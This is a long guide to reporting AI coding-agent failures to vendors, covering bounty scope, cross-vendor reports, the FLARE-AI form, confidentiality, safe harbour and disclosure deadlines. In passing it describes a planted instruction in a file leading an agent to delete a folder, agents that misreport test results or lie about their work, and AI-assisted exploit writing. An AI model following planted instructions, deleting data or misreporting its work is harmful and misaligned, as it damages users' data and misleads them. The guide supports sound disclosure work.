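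However, ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* reports that the programme's detailed rules require an issue to be one "that can be abused by an attacker to cause material harm". The issue must also have a clear set of steps that would address it, because OpenAI wants to reward bug fixes and will not pay for suggestions about general improvements. The deleted database does not meet the first requirement if no outsider could have caused the deletion.

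A triager is likely to apply the detailed rules, so a pure accident probably does not qualify. But an attack only has to be possible. If text in a project file can influence which database the agent deletes, the failure could be in scope even though the only loss so far was accidental. The answer to the question about bad intent on Longpre and colleagues' form therefore directly affects whether OpenAI will pay.

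A finder who suspects that an attacker could cause the failure should test that safely or describe it as untested, rather than invent an attacker to make the report eligible. OpenAI may also reward flaws outside its categories if they create a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". An accident with an obvious repair in the harness, such as restoring a missing approval prompt, has a fair chance of qualifying, much better than that of a general tendency to misreport test results.

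### Google, Microsoft, GitHub and Amazon

The policies that Piao and colleagues collected in 2025 give an idea of which reports other large vendors accept, though a finder should check the current rules. Google refused reports of jailbreaks partly because a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and partly because preventing all of them might be impossible. It had a separate channel for reporting abuse risks, which it regarded as often inherent in a product's features. When Longpre and colleagues looked at Google's AI bounty in January 2026, it accepted three of the four kinds of prompt attack that Google defines and sent the fourth, content violations, to other channels.

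Microsoft published a table for rating the severity of AI vulnerabilities and revised its AI rules more often than any other company in the study, mainly to adjust rewards. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, excluded some issues because it accepted the low risk as a trade-off between security and usability. Amazon excluded hallucinations and similar problems because they might concern only responsible use of AI, with no clear impact on an application's security.

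Google's argument about the user's own session makes sense for a chatbot, because someone who tricks it into writing something rude mainly affects what they see on their own screen. With a coding agent, the session may include the database of the user's company. An accident there can do serious damage without affecting any of the vendor's other customers, so a rule based on harm across accounts would not cover it.

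Other exclusions would also apply to agent failures. Seven companies in the study ruled out behaviour that they considered normal for a model, eight wanted more evidence of impact, and five excluded issues that testers could not reproduce reliably. A finder can address the last two by attaching the file lists and run counts. The first exclusion is harder to contest unless the behaviour contradicts the vendor's documentation.

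### The gap for behavioural failures

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems, which gives a wider view of what happens to failures with no attacker. The systems belong to three groups: four to AI developers, three to security organisations such as CERT/CC, and five to incident databases and similar bodies. They recorded what each system accepts, what reporters are asked to provide and what happens to a report afterwards.

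Five of the 12 channels in the survey accept reports of hazards, and none of those five belongs to an AI developer. Anthropic's form, Google's form and OpenAI's Bugcrowd form accept reports of vulnerabilities, and OpenAI's other form accepts reports of harmful content. The survey predates OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, but if that programme requires a possible attacker, it does not cover other hazards.

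But most of the real-world harm in Wang and colleagues' catalogue was accidental, and the channels that publish rewards and reply times mostly don't cover accidental harm.

Vendors have good reasons not to pay bounties for all bad model behaviour. A bounty needs a rule that two strangers can apply to the same report and agree on, such as "an outsider can read another customer's files" rather than "the agent should have known better". Paying for every poor decision by a model would also attract a great many reports, most of them without a specific fix. These reasons are weaker when the harness fails to enforce a documented limit, because the result can be compared with what the vendor promised, and there is often a particular piece of code to repair.

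A finder reporting a behavioural failure should first check what the vendor's documentation promises. If it says the tool will ask before changing files outside the project, and the tool did not ask, the finder can report this to the security channel and state the broken promise in the first sentence. The report should also describe the model's bad decision, but later, because a triager who first reads "Claude deleted my files" may take it for a complaint about the model's output.

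If the failure broke no promise the vendor made, the safety email or feedback form is the right place to report it, and the finder should not expect payment. The Claude Code quality problems showed that an ordinary product-feedback button is also worth using. Posting examples in public is reasonable only if the finder is fairly confident that an attacker could not use them.

### When the editor and the model come from different companies

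If one company makes the coding tool and another makes the model inside it, users should normally report a failure to the tool's vendor first. That vendor controls the harness, so it can block a harmful command whichever model wrote it.

If the comparison runs suggest that the model contributed to the failure, the finder should also report it to the model's developer. A finder who could not make those comparisons should tell both companies.

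Suppose Claude, running inside Cursor, follows an instruction planted in a file and deletes a folder. Anthropic's disclosure policy does not cover systems that other companies own or operate, so the finder should report the missing barrier in Cursor's harness to Cursor, and report to Anthropic that Claude followed the planted instruction. When a vulnerability affects several AI services, Anthropic asks finders to send each company a separate report. Each report should focus on what its recipient can change and mention that the other company has also received a report.

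The finder cannot count on either company to pass the report along. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with their competitors, even when the same flaw could affect both. The simplest approach is to check each company's terms on telling third parties, then send both reports on the same day. The finder may be paid less for a flaw that somebody else has to fix. Anthropic may pay $100 if it coordinates a third party's repair.

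The tool's vendor may have no reporting channel. In Piao and colleagues' study, 36% of all the companies lacked one, but only 8% of those that develop models did. Writing only to the model's developer is a poor substitute, because the developer cannot fix another company's harness. The finder can try the tool vendor's general support address or, if the failure is a vulnerability, report it to CERT/CC, which accepts reports about any company's product.

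### FLARE-AI's single form

A finder who writes to two vendors and a coordinator may have to fill in three different forms. The shortest form that Longpre and colleagues examined was OpenAI's on Bugcrowd, with seven fields. The longest, with 53, belonged to ATLAS, MITRE's project on attacks against AI systems. Shorter forms get more people to report but give the recipient less of what it needs for triage. Of the forms they examined, only CERT/CC's and Google's had a question about plans for publication.

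Of the 12 systems, only Anthropic's, CERT/CC's and the AI Incident Database's accepted anonymous reports. Anonymity can protect someone reporting a tool their employer uses, for example, but it makes it harder for the vendor to ask questions. Someone reporting a failure that shows up in only some runs should expect questions, and might prefer to use a pseudonym and a separate email address if the vendor's terms allow it.

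Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI to replace this repeated work with one form. Between June and August 2025 they consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including AI developers, coordinators, incident databases, universities and bounty platforms. In some sessions, security researchers used early prototypes to report real flaws they had already found. People who file reports wanted a short form but those who receive them wanted detail, so the form has six required fields and up to 30 in all. Later questions depend on earlier answers.

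The first page of FLARE-AI's form has the two questions about harm and bad intent, and a third about child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the third is yes, the form stops and directs the finder to the proper authorities, since even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Otherwise, the finder completes the form and can download the report without leaving a copy on FLARE-AI's servers. Other organisations' software can read the report's format, so the finder does not have to retype it for each recipient.

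The finder can also have FLARE-AI send the report to the developers, security agencies, coordinators and databases they choose. It suggests recipients based on the answers on the form. For instance, if the finder names Claude and Cursor as the affected products, the report is meant to reach both companies without the finder having to look up their addresses. Several organisations have agreed to connect their systems to FLARE-AI.

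The finder should check the suggested list of recipients before sending anything, because it can include incident databases as well as developers. A finder who wants to keep an unfixed vulnerability private may not want to notify a database yet. FLARE-AI is designed to send databases only public information, but even a brief public entry could tell an attacker where to look. It is safer to download the report, send it to the vendors first, and add other recipients later.

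No study has yet tested whether the FLARE-AI form increases the number of reports, speeds up triage or gets flaws fixed sooner. The prototype sessions helped to remove confusing terms and add missing options, but they did not test how vendors respond, and most of the experts were from North America and Europe. For now, the form is a convenient way to write one complete report and reuse it. A vendor that excludes behavioural failures from its bounty can still exclude them when they are reported through the form.

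## Confidentiality terms and legal protection for the person reporting

Choosing a reporting channel means accepting its terms. Most vendors ask the finder to keep the flaw private and test within certain limits, and in return they promise not to take legal action, a promise known as *safe harbour*. It is best to read the terms before sending a report, because under Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines*, for example, anyone who submits a vulnerability has accepted them. According to binreaper's *The Disclosure Gap* (2026), a pseudonymous researcher's comparison of five bounty platforms, a finder cannot later withdraw a report and publish independently.

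### What the finder agrees to keep private

The table compares the published terms. The row for OpenAI's security bounty reflects its rules of November 2025.

| Route | When the finder may publish | If the vendor never replies |
|---|---|---|
| Email to Cursor | No stated rule | No stated rule |
| Anthropic bug bounty | After Anthropic's written confirmation | The wait has no stated end |
| OpenAI security bounty | After OpenAI's authorisation, which it aims to give within 90 days | The finder still needs authorisation |
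| Microsoft bounty | In general terms after the fix, with exploit details 30 days later | No date applies without a fix |
| Private programme on HackerOne | Not at all, by default | The default still applies |
| OpenAI biology bounty | Not at all, under a non-disclosure agreement | The agreement still applies |

Reporting by plain email usually brings the fewest obligations. Cursor, for example, lists an address for vulnerability reports on its *Security* page and promises to acknowledge them within five business days. The page sets no rule about publication, but it also offers no safe harbour.

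A vendor may try to move an emailed report to a private bounty programme with stricter confidentiality terms. According to Mindgard's *Cursor 0day*, the security company emailed Cursor about a flaw on 15 December 2025. A month later, Cursor's head of security explained that an automatic invitation to its private bounty programme on HackerOne had failed, and invited Mindgard manually. Mindgard then resubmitted the report there. HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* impose strict non-disclosure on private programmes by default, and advise anyone who intends to publish not to join one. The previous version, the *Vulnerability Disclosure Guidelines* of 2019, suggested writing to the vendor outside the programme instead, but warned that its safe harbour might not apply. Before accepting such an invitation, a finder can ask to continue by email or ask for written permission to publish.

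Anthropic's bounty is public, and Anthropic fully supports researchers' right to publish but asks to coordinate the timing. It also asks finders not to reveal that a vulnerability exists until they have "received written confirmation from us". The rules don't specify what Anthropic has to confirm, though permission to publish is the natural reading, and they set no time limit. Anthropic follows other rules for flaws it finds in other people's software, but those generally don't cover the reports it receives.

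Anthropic's request also covers telling third parties. Read literally, that includes coordinators such as CERT/CC, which many finders would turn to if a vendor stopped answering. The request does not stop a finder from reporting a similar flaw in another company's product, and Anthropic promises never to restrict such reports.

Anthropic also asks finders to follow HackerOne's disclosure rules, which allow publication as a last resort when a vendor doesn't respond. Under the version of 27 July 2026, the vendor must have ignored a formal request for disclosure for 180 days, despite a reminder at least every 30 days. However, finders can make that request only for a closed report, so the 180 days can't begin while the vendor leaves the report open. The last resort also doesn't apply if the vendor refuses the request, since a refusal is a response, or if the programme's own policy prohibits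 publication, as Anthropic's request for written confirmation probably does.

The 2019 version was more generous, letting the finder publish after 180 days if the vendor was "unable or unwilling" to give a timeline, which covered refusals as well as silence. Mindgard published on 14 July 2026, 180 days after filing its report on HackerOne and 13 days before the rules changed. Mindgard does not mention the 180-day rule, and the private programme's non-disclosure default may have overridden it. Cursor took responsibility for its slow communication in *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* and did not accuse Mindgard of breaking any terms. Other vendors may be less forgiving, and a finder who publishes early can lose the reward and the safe harbour. HackerOne gives a final warning for a first unauthorised disclosure and a permanent ban for a second, according to binreaper.

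OpenAI's security bounty requires finders to keep the details confidential until the company's security team authorises their release. The team aims to do this within 90 days of receiving a report, but finders still need authorisation if it misses that target. The programme also follows the standard terms of its platform, Bugcrowd, which prohibits disclosure when a programme's rules don't address it or are unclear about it. The 90-day target is an improvement on the bounty's original rules, which forbade publication, as TechTarget reported. According to SecurityWeek, the Safety Bug Bounty follows the security bounty's rules with several additions, so the same restriction probably applies there.

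OpenAI's policy on CVE numbers is milder. OpenAI asks finders not to publicise the details of a flaw while it works on a fix, and offers to agree a timeline once a fix or sufficient mitigation is in place. This request no longer seems to apply if OpenAI decides not to fix the flaw. The bounty's confidentiality rule has no such limit, so someone who reported a flaw through the bounty would still need authorisation to disclose it.

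Microsoft doesn't allow a finder to tell third parties about a flaw or put it in a conference submission until the flaw is fixed. Microsoft may pay the bounty before then, but payment doesn't give the finder permission to publish. A finder who imposes a deadline for the fix at any point loses the bounty, and one who breaks the confidentiality rule may have to pay it back. Finders can opt out of the bounty by email, but Microsoft still expects them to follow coordinated disclosure. GitHub runs its own programme, so someone reporting a flaw in Copilot should read GitHub's terms as well.

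The strictest arrangement is a non-disclosure agreement, a contract to keep information secret. A finder who breaks one can be sued even if everything they published was true. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) invited vetted testers to look for a jailbreak in Codex Desktop, and put all their prompts, completions, findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement. Because the agreement covers communications, a tester whose report went unanswered could not publish that fact. The announcement gives no end date for the agreement.

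If one of these testers saw Codex delete the wrong folder, that might count as a finding even though it has nothing to do with biology. Anyone joining a private programme should ask in writing, before signing, whether the agreement covers unrelated failures. The finder should also check, with Google or any other vendor, what ends the confidentiality period, who counts as a third party, and whether anything changes if the vendor doesn't reply.

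### Why vendors want confidentiality

OpenAI argues that keeping a vulnerability private can protect users until the company has a solution or a sufficient mitigation. Anthropic gives much the same reason, and Microsoft's extra 30 days give people time to install the update. These are good reasons when an attacker could use the details. The reason is stronger for the biology bounty, where a successful finding is a prompt that gets a model to give dangerous information. Publishing that prompt would cause the harm the programme is meant to prevent.

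But these arguments support only a temporary delay. If a vendor has decided not to fix a flaw, waiting won't produce a patch, and users can't protect themselves from a problem they don't know about. TechTarget says non-disclosure agreements have long frustrated security researchers by denying them credit and letting vendors fix flaws without telling the public.

### What safe harbour promises

In its unusually detailed safe harbour, Microsoft promises not to sue, pursue criminal action or notify the police over accidental or good-faith violations of its bounty terms. It treats research within those terms as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against computer misuse. That law punishes access without authorisation, so the owner's permission removes much of the case against the researcher. Microsoft also waives claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act,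 which restricts breaking the technical protections on copyrighted software. GitHub's safe harbour is almost identical.

Anthropic, Microsoft and GitHub each reserve the right to decide alone whether a finder acted in good faith, so the finder depends on the judgement of a company they may be in dispute with. HackerOne advises companies against this. It recommends that the two sides try to agree and look to common research practice if they can't, and that the company never remove the protection retroactively. At Microsoft and GitHub, contacting the company before a doubtful test counts significantly in the finder's favour, so a short email beforehand is worth the delay.

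A reporter who makes threats can lose the protection. Anthropic requires reports to be unconditional, and OpenAI denies safe harbour to anyone who uses threats or similar tactics to force a response. Microsoft's conduct rules forbid threatening to publish in order to change a decision, but allow publishing in line with its disclosure policy. "I plan to publish an account in March" is therefore safer than "Change your decision or I will publish".

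A company can waive only its own legal claims. Suppose a finder tests Claude inside Cursor, on a project stored on GitHub and connected to an employer's database. Anthropic's safe harbour does not prevent Cursor, GitHub or the employer from suing. If another party takes legal action against a finder who followed the rules, Microsoft and GitHub promise to make it known that the finder did so. They also promise not to share the finder's name with an affected third party without written permission. This could help, but neither company offers to defend the finder or pay the costs.

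A company's promise does not bind prosecutors either. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced it would no longer seek criminal charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. The department could reverse this policy without a change in the law. The policy also does not stop a company from suing, and it has no force in other countries.

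### Extending safe harbour to AI research

Most vendor safe harbours are meant for people looking for security vulnerabilities, and may not cover someone testing whether an agent lies about its work. Anthropic excludes adversarial testing of its models and problems with their responses from its disclosure policy, and its legal promise covers research that follows that policy. Someone who emails Anthropic about a behavioural failure may therefore not be bound by the policy's restriction on publishing, but may also lack clear legal protection. OpenAI, by contrast, extends its security bounty's safe harbour to research on model issues that follows the bounty's rules.

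*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues for wider protection. AI companies write terms of service to deter misuse, and enforce them partly by suspending accounts. But safety testers often have to do what misusers do, such as trying to make the model break its rules. Some researchers therefore fear losing their accounts or facing legal trouble for their work. The paper proposes that developers promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts.

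The paper examined seven leading developers. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, wrote in a summary for policymakers that few companies empower outside researchers to test their systems, and that a safe harbour would increase the scale, diversity and independence of evaluations. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) pointed out that Congress encouraged companies to protect security research but had not done the same for AI safety research.

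A company often cannot tell a tester from an attacker by their requests. If anyone could avoid a ban by claiming to do research, bans would be of little use. Testers could partly solve this by identifying themselves in advance, as Anthropic already requires of bounty participants, but this doesn't help someone who finds a failure by accident or needs to stay anonymous.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a later paper by Longpre and other researchers, called for disclosure programmes that cover a broad range of AI flaws and include safe harbour. HackerOne (2026) launched its own AI safe harbour on 20 January as standard wording for companies to adopt. It lists that paper and Klyman and colleagues' proposal among the recommendations that its safe harbour aligns with.

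HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* defines research to include good-faith testing for an "unintended outcome", which is broad enough to cover a coding tool's accidental deletion or false report about tests. A company that adopts the statement exempts such research from terms of service that would interfere with it. The company also promises not to take legal action, even if the researcher bypassed technical protections. If somebody else sues the researcher, the company promises to confirm on request that the work was in good faith.

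The statement does not mention account suspensions. A researcher could argue that an exemption from the terms leaves no grounds for a ban, but an automated system might impose one before anyone considered the argument. Adopting the statement also does not change a programme's scope, so a vendor could protect research on behavioural failures and still refuse to pay for it.

HackerOne's announcement named no company that had adopted the new statement. New programmes on the platform get the older security safe harbour by default, but have to opt in to the AI version. According to Anthropic's policy record, its earlier disclosure programme had the older safe harbour, but this may not have carried over to the current bounty. A finder can check the bounty's page for a badge for each safe harbour.

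Government protection is less certain for AI research than for security research. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the Justice Department's policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". The copyright exemption for security research is temporary. It is up for renewal for 2027 to 2030, according to disclose.io's weekly bulletin *Policy Pulse* (2026).

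### Customers, researchers and computer misuse

A customer whose AI agent deleted their files has little need for safe harbour, because they used the product as intended on their own computer and can describe what happened to their own data. Their legal position changes as they start to investigate. Rerunning the task in a container with invented files is still close to ordinary use, but trying to open another customer's files or bypass a restriction on the vendor's servers goes beyond it and could break computer misuse law if done without permission.

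In the invented Tool T case, the finder suspects that someone who can edit the project's settings could choose which folder the agent empties. Testing this on the finder's own machine would touch nobody else's data, so the risk under computer misuse law is low. The test might still break the vendor's terms of service if the terms forbid attempts to get around the tool's protections. The finder should look for a safe harbour that covers the test, or ask the vendor first.

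The most likely penalty for breaking those terms is probably a closed account. Losing the account could cost someone who uses a coding agent at work more than most bounties pay, and it would also prevent them from checking the fix. They should save the transcripts and session identifiers before testing anything that might look like misuse.

A customer who reports a broken promise to the security channel may also unintentionally take on a researcher's obligations, including a confidentiality rule that may stop them from warning other users. This restriction is usually reasonable if the failure could help an attacker. If the failure is clearly an accident, the customer can use ordinary support or the safety address instead, or ask the security team for permission to publish a general warning straight away. A warning such as "Keep backups, because version 4.2 can delete files outside the project"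 would help users without showing how to trigger the failure.

### Contracts and defamation

Some software licences also forbid customers from publishing test results without the vendor's consent. These terms are known as DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose database tests displeased Oracle. A broadly worded clause could cover a run count such as "15 failures in 20 runs". In the United States, the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids terms in standard contracts that stop individuals from publishing honest reviews, but it may not help a company that negotiated its own contract. Someone who found the failure at work should also check their employer's confidentiality rules, since the transcript may contain the employer's code.

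The bounty's terms can also restrict the finder's own claims. Microsoft caps damages connected with its programme at $100 and sends most disputes with US finders to individual arbitration. These limits concern the programme, so they should not affect a separate claim for data that a Microsoft tool destroyed. A customer with a large loss should still speak to a lawyer before filing a bounty report.

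Defamation is a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. Companies can sue for it, and even a weak claim can be expensive to defend. In the United States, a company suing over a matter of public concern generally has to prove that the statement was false. In England, a company must first show that the statement caused, or was likely to cause, it serious financial loss, and the publisher then has to prove that the statement was substantially true.

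The finder's best protection is to publish only what the evidence supports. Transcripts and file lists can prove that "Tool T 4.2 emptied a folder outside the project in 15 of 20 runs", but not that "the vendor knew about this and hid it", which is a claim about what people knew and intended. If the vendor did not answer, the finder can give the dates of the emails and let readers draw their own conclusions.

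## Setting a deadline for publication

A confidentiality rule with no end date lets the vendor decide when, or whether, users hear about a flaw. A deadline gives the finder part of that decision. The finder tells the vendor, usually in the first report, that the details will become public on a particular date, and the vendor has until then to fix the flaw.

A publication deadline gives the vendor time to work on a fix while attackers don't have the details, and it lets users learn about the problem even if the vendor has done nothing. It also gives the vendor a reason to act quickly, because a vendor that misses the deadline has to explain to its customers why a published flaw is still open.

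A deadline is a compromise between private reporting and full disclosure. Google (2010) saw no consensus on which of the two was safer for users.

### From 45 days to 90

In 2000, CERT/CC adopted a policy of publishing flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had a patch, with exceptions for cases such as flaws already under attack. Critics had accused CERT/CC of letting reports sit for years, so the policy was a large concession to supporters of full disclosure.

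Project Zero, a Google team that has looked for serious flaws in widely used software since 2014, made 90 days the usual deadline. For more than a decade before 2014, Google's researchers had left the timing to vendors. According to Google Project Zero (2019), many fixes took over six months and some never came. ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws* noted that other research teams modelled their own deadlines on Project Zero's.

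The team adjusted the rule several times. From February 2015, it gave vendors a grace period of up to 14 days after the deadline if they could ship a fix in that time, because some companies' monthly updates had fallen just after the deadline. In 2020 the team tried publishing on day 90 even when the vendor had fixed the flaw early, according to ITPro's *Google’s Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures*.

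Google Project Zero followed with its "90+30" rule in 2021. A vendor had 90 days to release a patch. If it met that deadline, Project Zero waited 30 days after the patch before publishing the details, so that users could install it. If there was no patch by then, Project Zero published the details on day 90. In the examples in *90+30 policy*, a patch on day 47 led to publication on day 77, and a patch on day 83 led to publication on day 113.

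### The November 2026 changes

On 13 November 2026, Project Zero replaced this rule with one it calls "Full X", where X is the number of days between the report and publication. The team now publishes after 90 days whether or not the vendor has a fix, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. The new rule removes both the extra month for installing patches and the grace period.

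If attackers are already using a flaw, Google's seven-day deadline applies instead. Project Zero may also publish early if somebody else has released the details or if the vendor asks it to. Hardware makers may still get more time, but by July 2025 the team had granted only 10 extensions of any kind in 2,103 cases. The longest wait was 216 days, for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

Three days later, Anthropic announced a change to its own policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, which covers flaws it finds in other people's software. For reports made on or after 1 January 2027, the deadline is 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 days for all others. Earlier reports keep the 90-day deadline. Once a patch is available, Anthropic will generally wait 30 days before publishing the full technical details, down from 45.

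Anthropic leaves more room for negotiation than Project Zero. A vendor making progress can ask for 14 more days. For a flaw under active attack, the target is seven days, with a possible seven more. If the vendor doesn't answer within 15 days, Anthropic will try to bring in a coordinator and then publish on schedule. It will also agree on separate timetables for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

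Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect the deadline. Project Zero ignores severity because it affects how much damage an attacker can do, not how likely the attacker is to find the flaw. Anthropic takes severity into account, which puts pressure on vendors where it matters most but relies on a rating that people dispute.

The table shows when the details would come out if a finder reported a serious flaw on 1 March 2027, with no extensions and no attacks under way.

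| Rule | No fix | Fix on 20 March | Fix on 25 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 30 days | 31 March | 19 April (full details) | 31 March, before the fix |
| Project Zero, 60 days | 30 April | 30 April | 30 April |
| Former 90+30 rule | 30 May | 19 April | 25 May |

If a vendor fixes the flaw on 20 March, Project Zero keeps the details secret for 11 days longer than under the old rule. A later fix leaves users less time to install it before publication. If the fix comes out on 25 April, they have five days, down from 30 under the old rule.

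Anthropic's row involves some interpretation. Its policy is to share details at the deadline or when a patch comes out, whichever is earlier, but also to withhold full technical details for 30 days after a patch. *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, called an older version of these two rules contradictory. The new version keeps both rules but with shorter time periods. The policy most likely means that a short description comes first and the full technical details follow.

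### Who has to follow these deadlines

Project Zero and Anthropic wrote these policies for flaws they find themselves. The vendors that receive their reports haven't agreed to the policies, and people who report flaws to Anthropic can't rely on them either. If Anthropic found a serious flaw in another company's coding tool on 1 March 2027 and reported it that day, it would plan to publish on 31 March. Someone who reported an equally serious flaw in Claude Code through Anthropic's bounty would have no publication date, because Anthropic asks them to wait for its written confirmation.

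OpenAI aims to authorise publication of flaws in its own products within 90 days. For flaws it finds in other organisations' software, its *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) leaves the timetable open by default, because OpenAI expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which might take longer to resolve. Anthropic and Project Zero have since used the growth in AI-found bugs to argue for shorter deadlines.

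Google asks people who report flaws to it to give reasonable advance notice before they publish, according to its *Expanding Transparency*. It will also publish many of the best reports. If a report is submitted on or after 1 December 2026 and earns at least $10,000, Google will publish it automatically, no sooner than 30 days after the fix.

A finder who has accepted no confidentiality terms can use any of these schedules. Project Zero encourages other researchers to set deadlines, partly because some vendors had been prioritizing the bugs it reported over those reported without a deadline. An independent finder who sets no deadline may wait longer for a fix.

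### Testing the reasons for less time

Both organisations attribute the change to AI, arguing that other people are now more likely to find the same flaw during the embargo. Project Zero adds that attackers can turn a patch into a working attack almost at once, and that there are now too many flaws for case-by-case negotiation to be practical. These arguments support different parts of the new rules.

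The best reason for a shorter deadline for the fix is that someone else may discover the same flaw in the meantime. Such rediscovery was common even before AI. In *Over 95% of the 1,600 vulnerabilities discovered by Google's Project Zero*, Mayersen described research on more than 4,300 vulnerabilities, 15% to 20% of which were independently rediscovered within a year. For Android vulnerabilities, the figure was 14% within 60 days and 20% within 90. At a steady rate, about 7% would be rediscovered within 30 days, so cutting the deadline from 90 days to 30 would have prevented rediscovery during the embargo for about 13 in every 100 Android vulnerabilities.

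Those rates have probably risen, although the recent evidence is mostly counts and individual cases. Google now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, but some of that increase may come from Google receiving more reports overall. In The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the security researcher Himanshu Anand says he reported a serious flaw in an online shop in April 2026 and learned that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. Another researcher agreed on a five-day embargo with Linux distributors, but it lasted a few hours because other people had found and published the same class of flaw.

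Rumours can have a similar effect. Word of two flaws in the programming language PHP got out before the planned release of the fixes in October. People then started using AI to search for the flaws, Ondřej Surý, who maintains PHP packages for Linux systems, told The Indian Express (*Who keeps the internet running*). The maintainers released the fixes a day early. A month later, the research firm that had reported the PHP flaws had to publish a Java flaw early after another leak, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026).

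But publishing a flaw before there is a fix reveals it to all attackers, not just those who would rediscover it themselves. A shorter deadline therefore protects users only if it makes the vendor work faster or if users can act on the warning.

The speed of exploitation matters mainly after a fix is released, because comparing the software before and after the patch shows where the flaw was. Anand did this with patches for React, a popular web framework, and had a working exploit in 30 minutes with a language model's help. Similar work used to take experts days. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model turned recently disclosed Firefox and Windows flaws into exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each.

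Project Zero concludes that waiting a month after a patch to publish details gives users a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic has kept a 30-day wait so that users have time to install the fix. They disagree partly about which attackers matter. Capable attackers need only the patch, but a detailed write-up still saves others some work. How quickly either group can exploit a flaw doesn't show how long a vendor needs to write the patch.

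The growing number of vulnerabilities is a stronger argument for a fixed deadline than for a short one. Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found a few a year, and it can no longer negotiate with each vendor over whether a bug counts as fixed. A fixed 90-day deadline would remove that work as well as a 30-day one. Vendors also have more vulnerabilities to deal with. VulnCheck has counted more than 100,000 newly discovered vulnerabilities in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*.

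### Whether publication speeds up repairs

The best-known statistical study is *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, by Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010). They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a company that published vulnerability information, to model how long vendors took to release patches. They compared how likely a vendor was to patch a still-unpatched flaw at a given moment, before and after the flaw became public.

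Publishing a flaw made its vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to respond on any given day. If that chance is otherwise constant, a vendor that would have taken another 50 days on average would take about 20. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source vendors were faster than closed-source ones.

Arora and colleagues could not assign flaws at random to early or late publication, so some of the difference may have other causes. They measured what happened after a flaw became public, which supports publishing when a vendor misses the deadline. Their results are weaker evidence that the threat of publication works on its own, and they cannot show whether a 30-day deadline is better than a 90-day one.

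Project Zero's own figures cover 1,927 flaws it had reported under deadline since February 2015. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and 238 of the remaining 298 (80%) in the 14-day grace period. At the average rate of the first 90 days, they would have fixed only about 25% of the remaining flaws in those 14 days. The simplest explanation is that vendors were working to the deadline, although some of those fixes may have been due then anyway.

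By July 2025, vendors had missed the deadline for 95 of the 2,131 flaws in Project Zero's full record. Project Zero also reports that one vendor's response became 40% faster over seven years. The team chose these examples itself and had no comparison group, and vendors may have improved for reasons other than the deadline.

Project Zero's 2020 policy had the same basic design as the new one. It set publication for day 90 whether the fix came early or late, so a vendor that patched quickly gained more time for its users to update. Project Zero saw no significant change in how long vendors took to develop patches, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google to Delay Publishing Vulnerability Details for 30 Days*. The new policy may do better because the period itself will shrink, but there is no evidence of that yet.

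### Objections from vendors and maintainers

Before changing its policy, Project Zero consulted the vendors to which it reports the most bugs. They worried most that a sudden switch would expose unfixed flaws while they were still speeding up their repairs. They also warned that a harsh deadline could push them to fix the bugs Project Zero reported before more serious ones, and that vendors with no hope of meeting it might stop trying. The staged schedule addresses the worry about a sudden switch. The concern about priorities is harder to answer, because Project Zero has found that vendors do favour reports with a deadline.

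Microsoft objects on principle to publishing before a fix. In May 2026 a researcher released attack code for six unfixed flaws in Microsoft's products without warning, and Computer Weekly's *Microsoft hits out over irresponsible vulnerability disclosure* quotes the company as calling such uncoordinated releases "never justifiable". A deadline is much fairer to the vendor than no notice, but if the vendor misses it, the result for users may be much the same.

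Project Zero used to reply that publishing a few unfixed flaws barely helped attackers, because turning a report into a reliable attack took so much skill and work that anyone able to do it could find flaws of their own. AI has weakened this argument. If attacks now take so little work that deadlines should be shorter, publishing an unfixed flaw is also more dangerous than it was in 2019.

For the people who maintain open-source software, often without pay, the problem is workload. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins told ITPro's readers to expect maintainers to "burn out and give up". Luta Security, a consultancy, points out that even when AI writes a patch, people have to test that it breaks nothing else. Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero replied that volunteer projects had taken less than 30 days to fix every bug the team reported to them in 2026, except one that took 31. This is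 an impressive record, but a volunteer will probably give a detailed report from Project Zero more attention than an average one.

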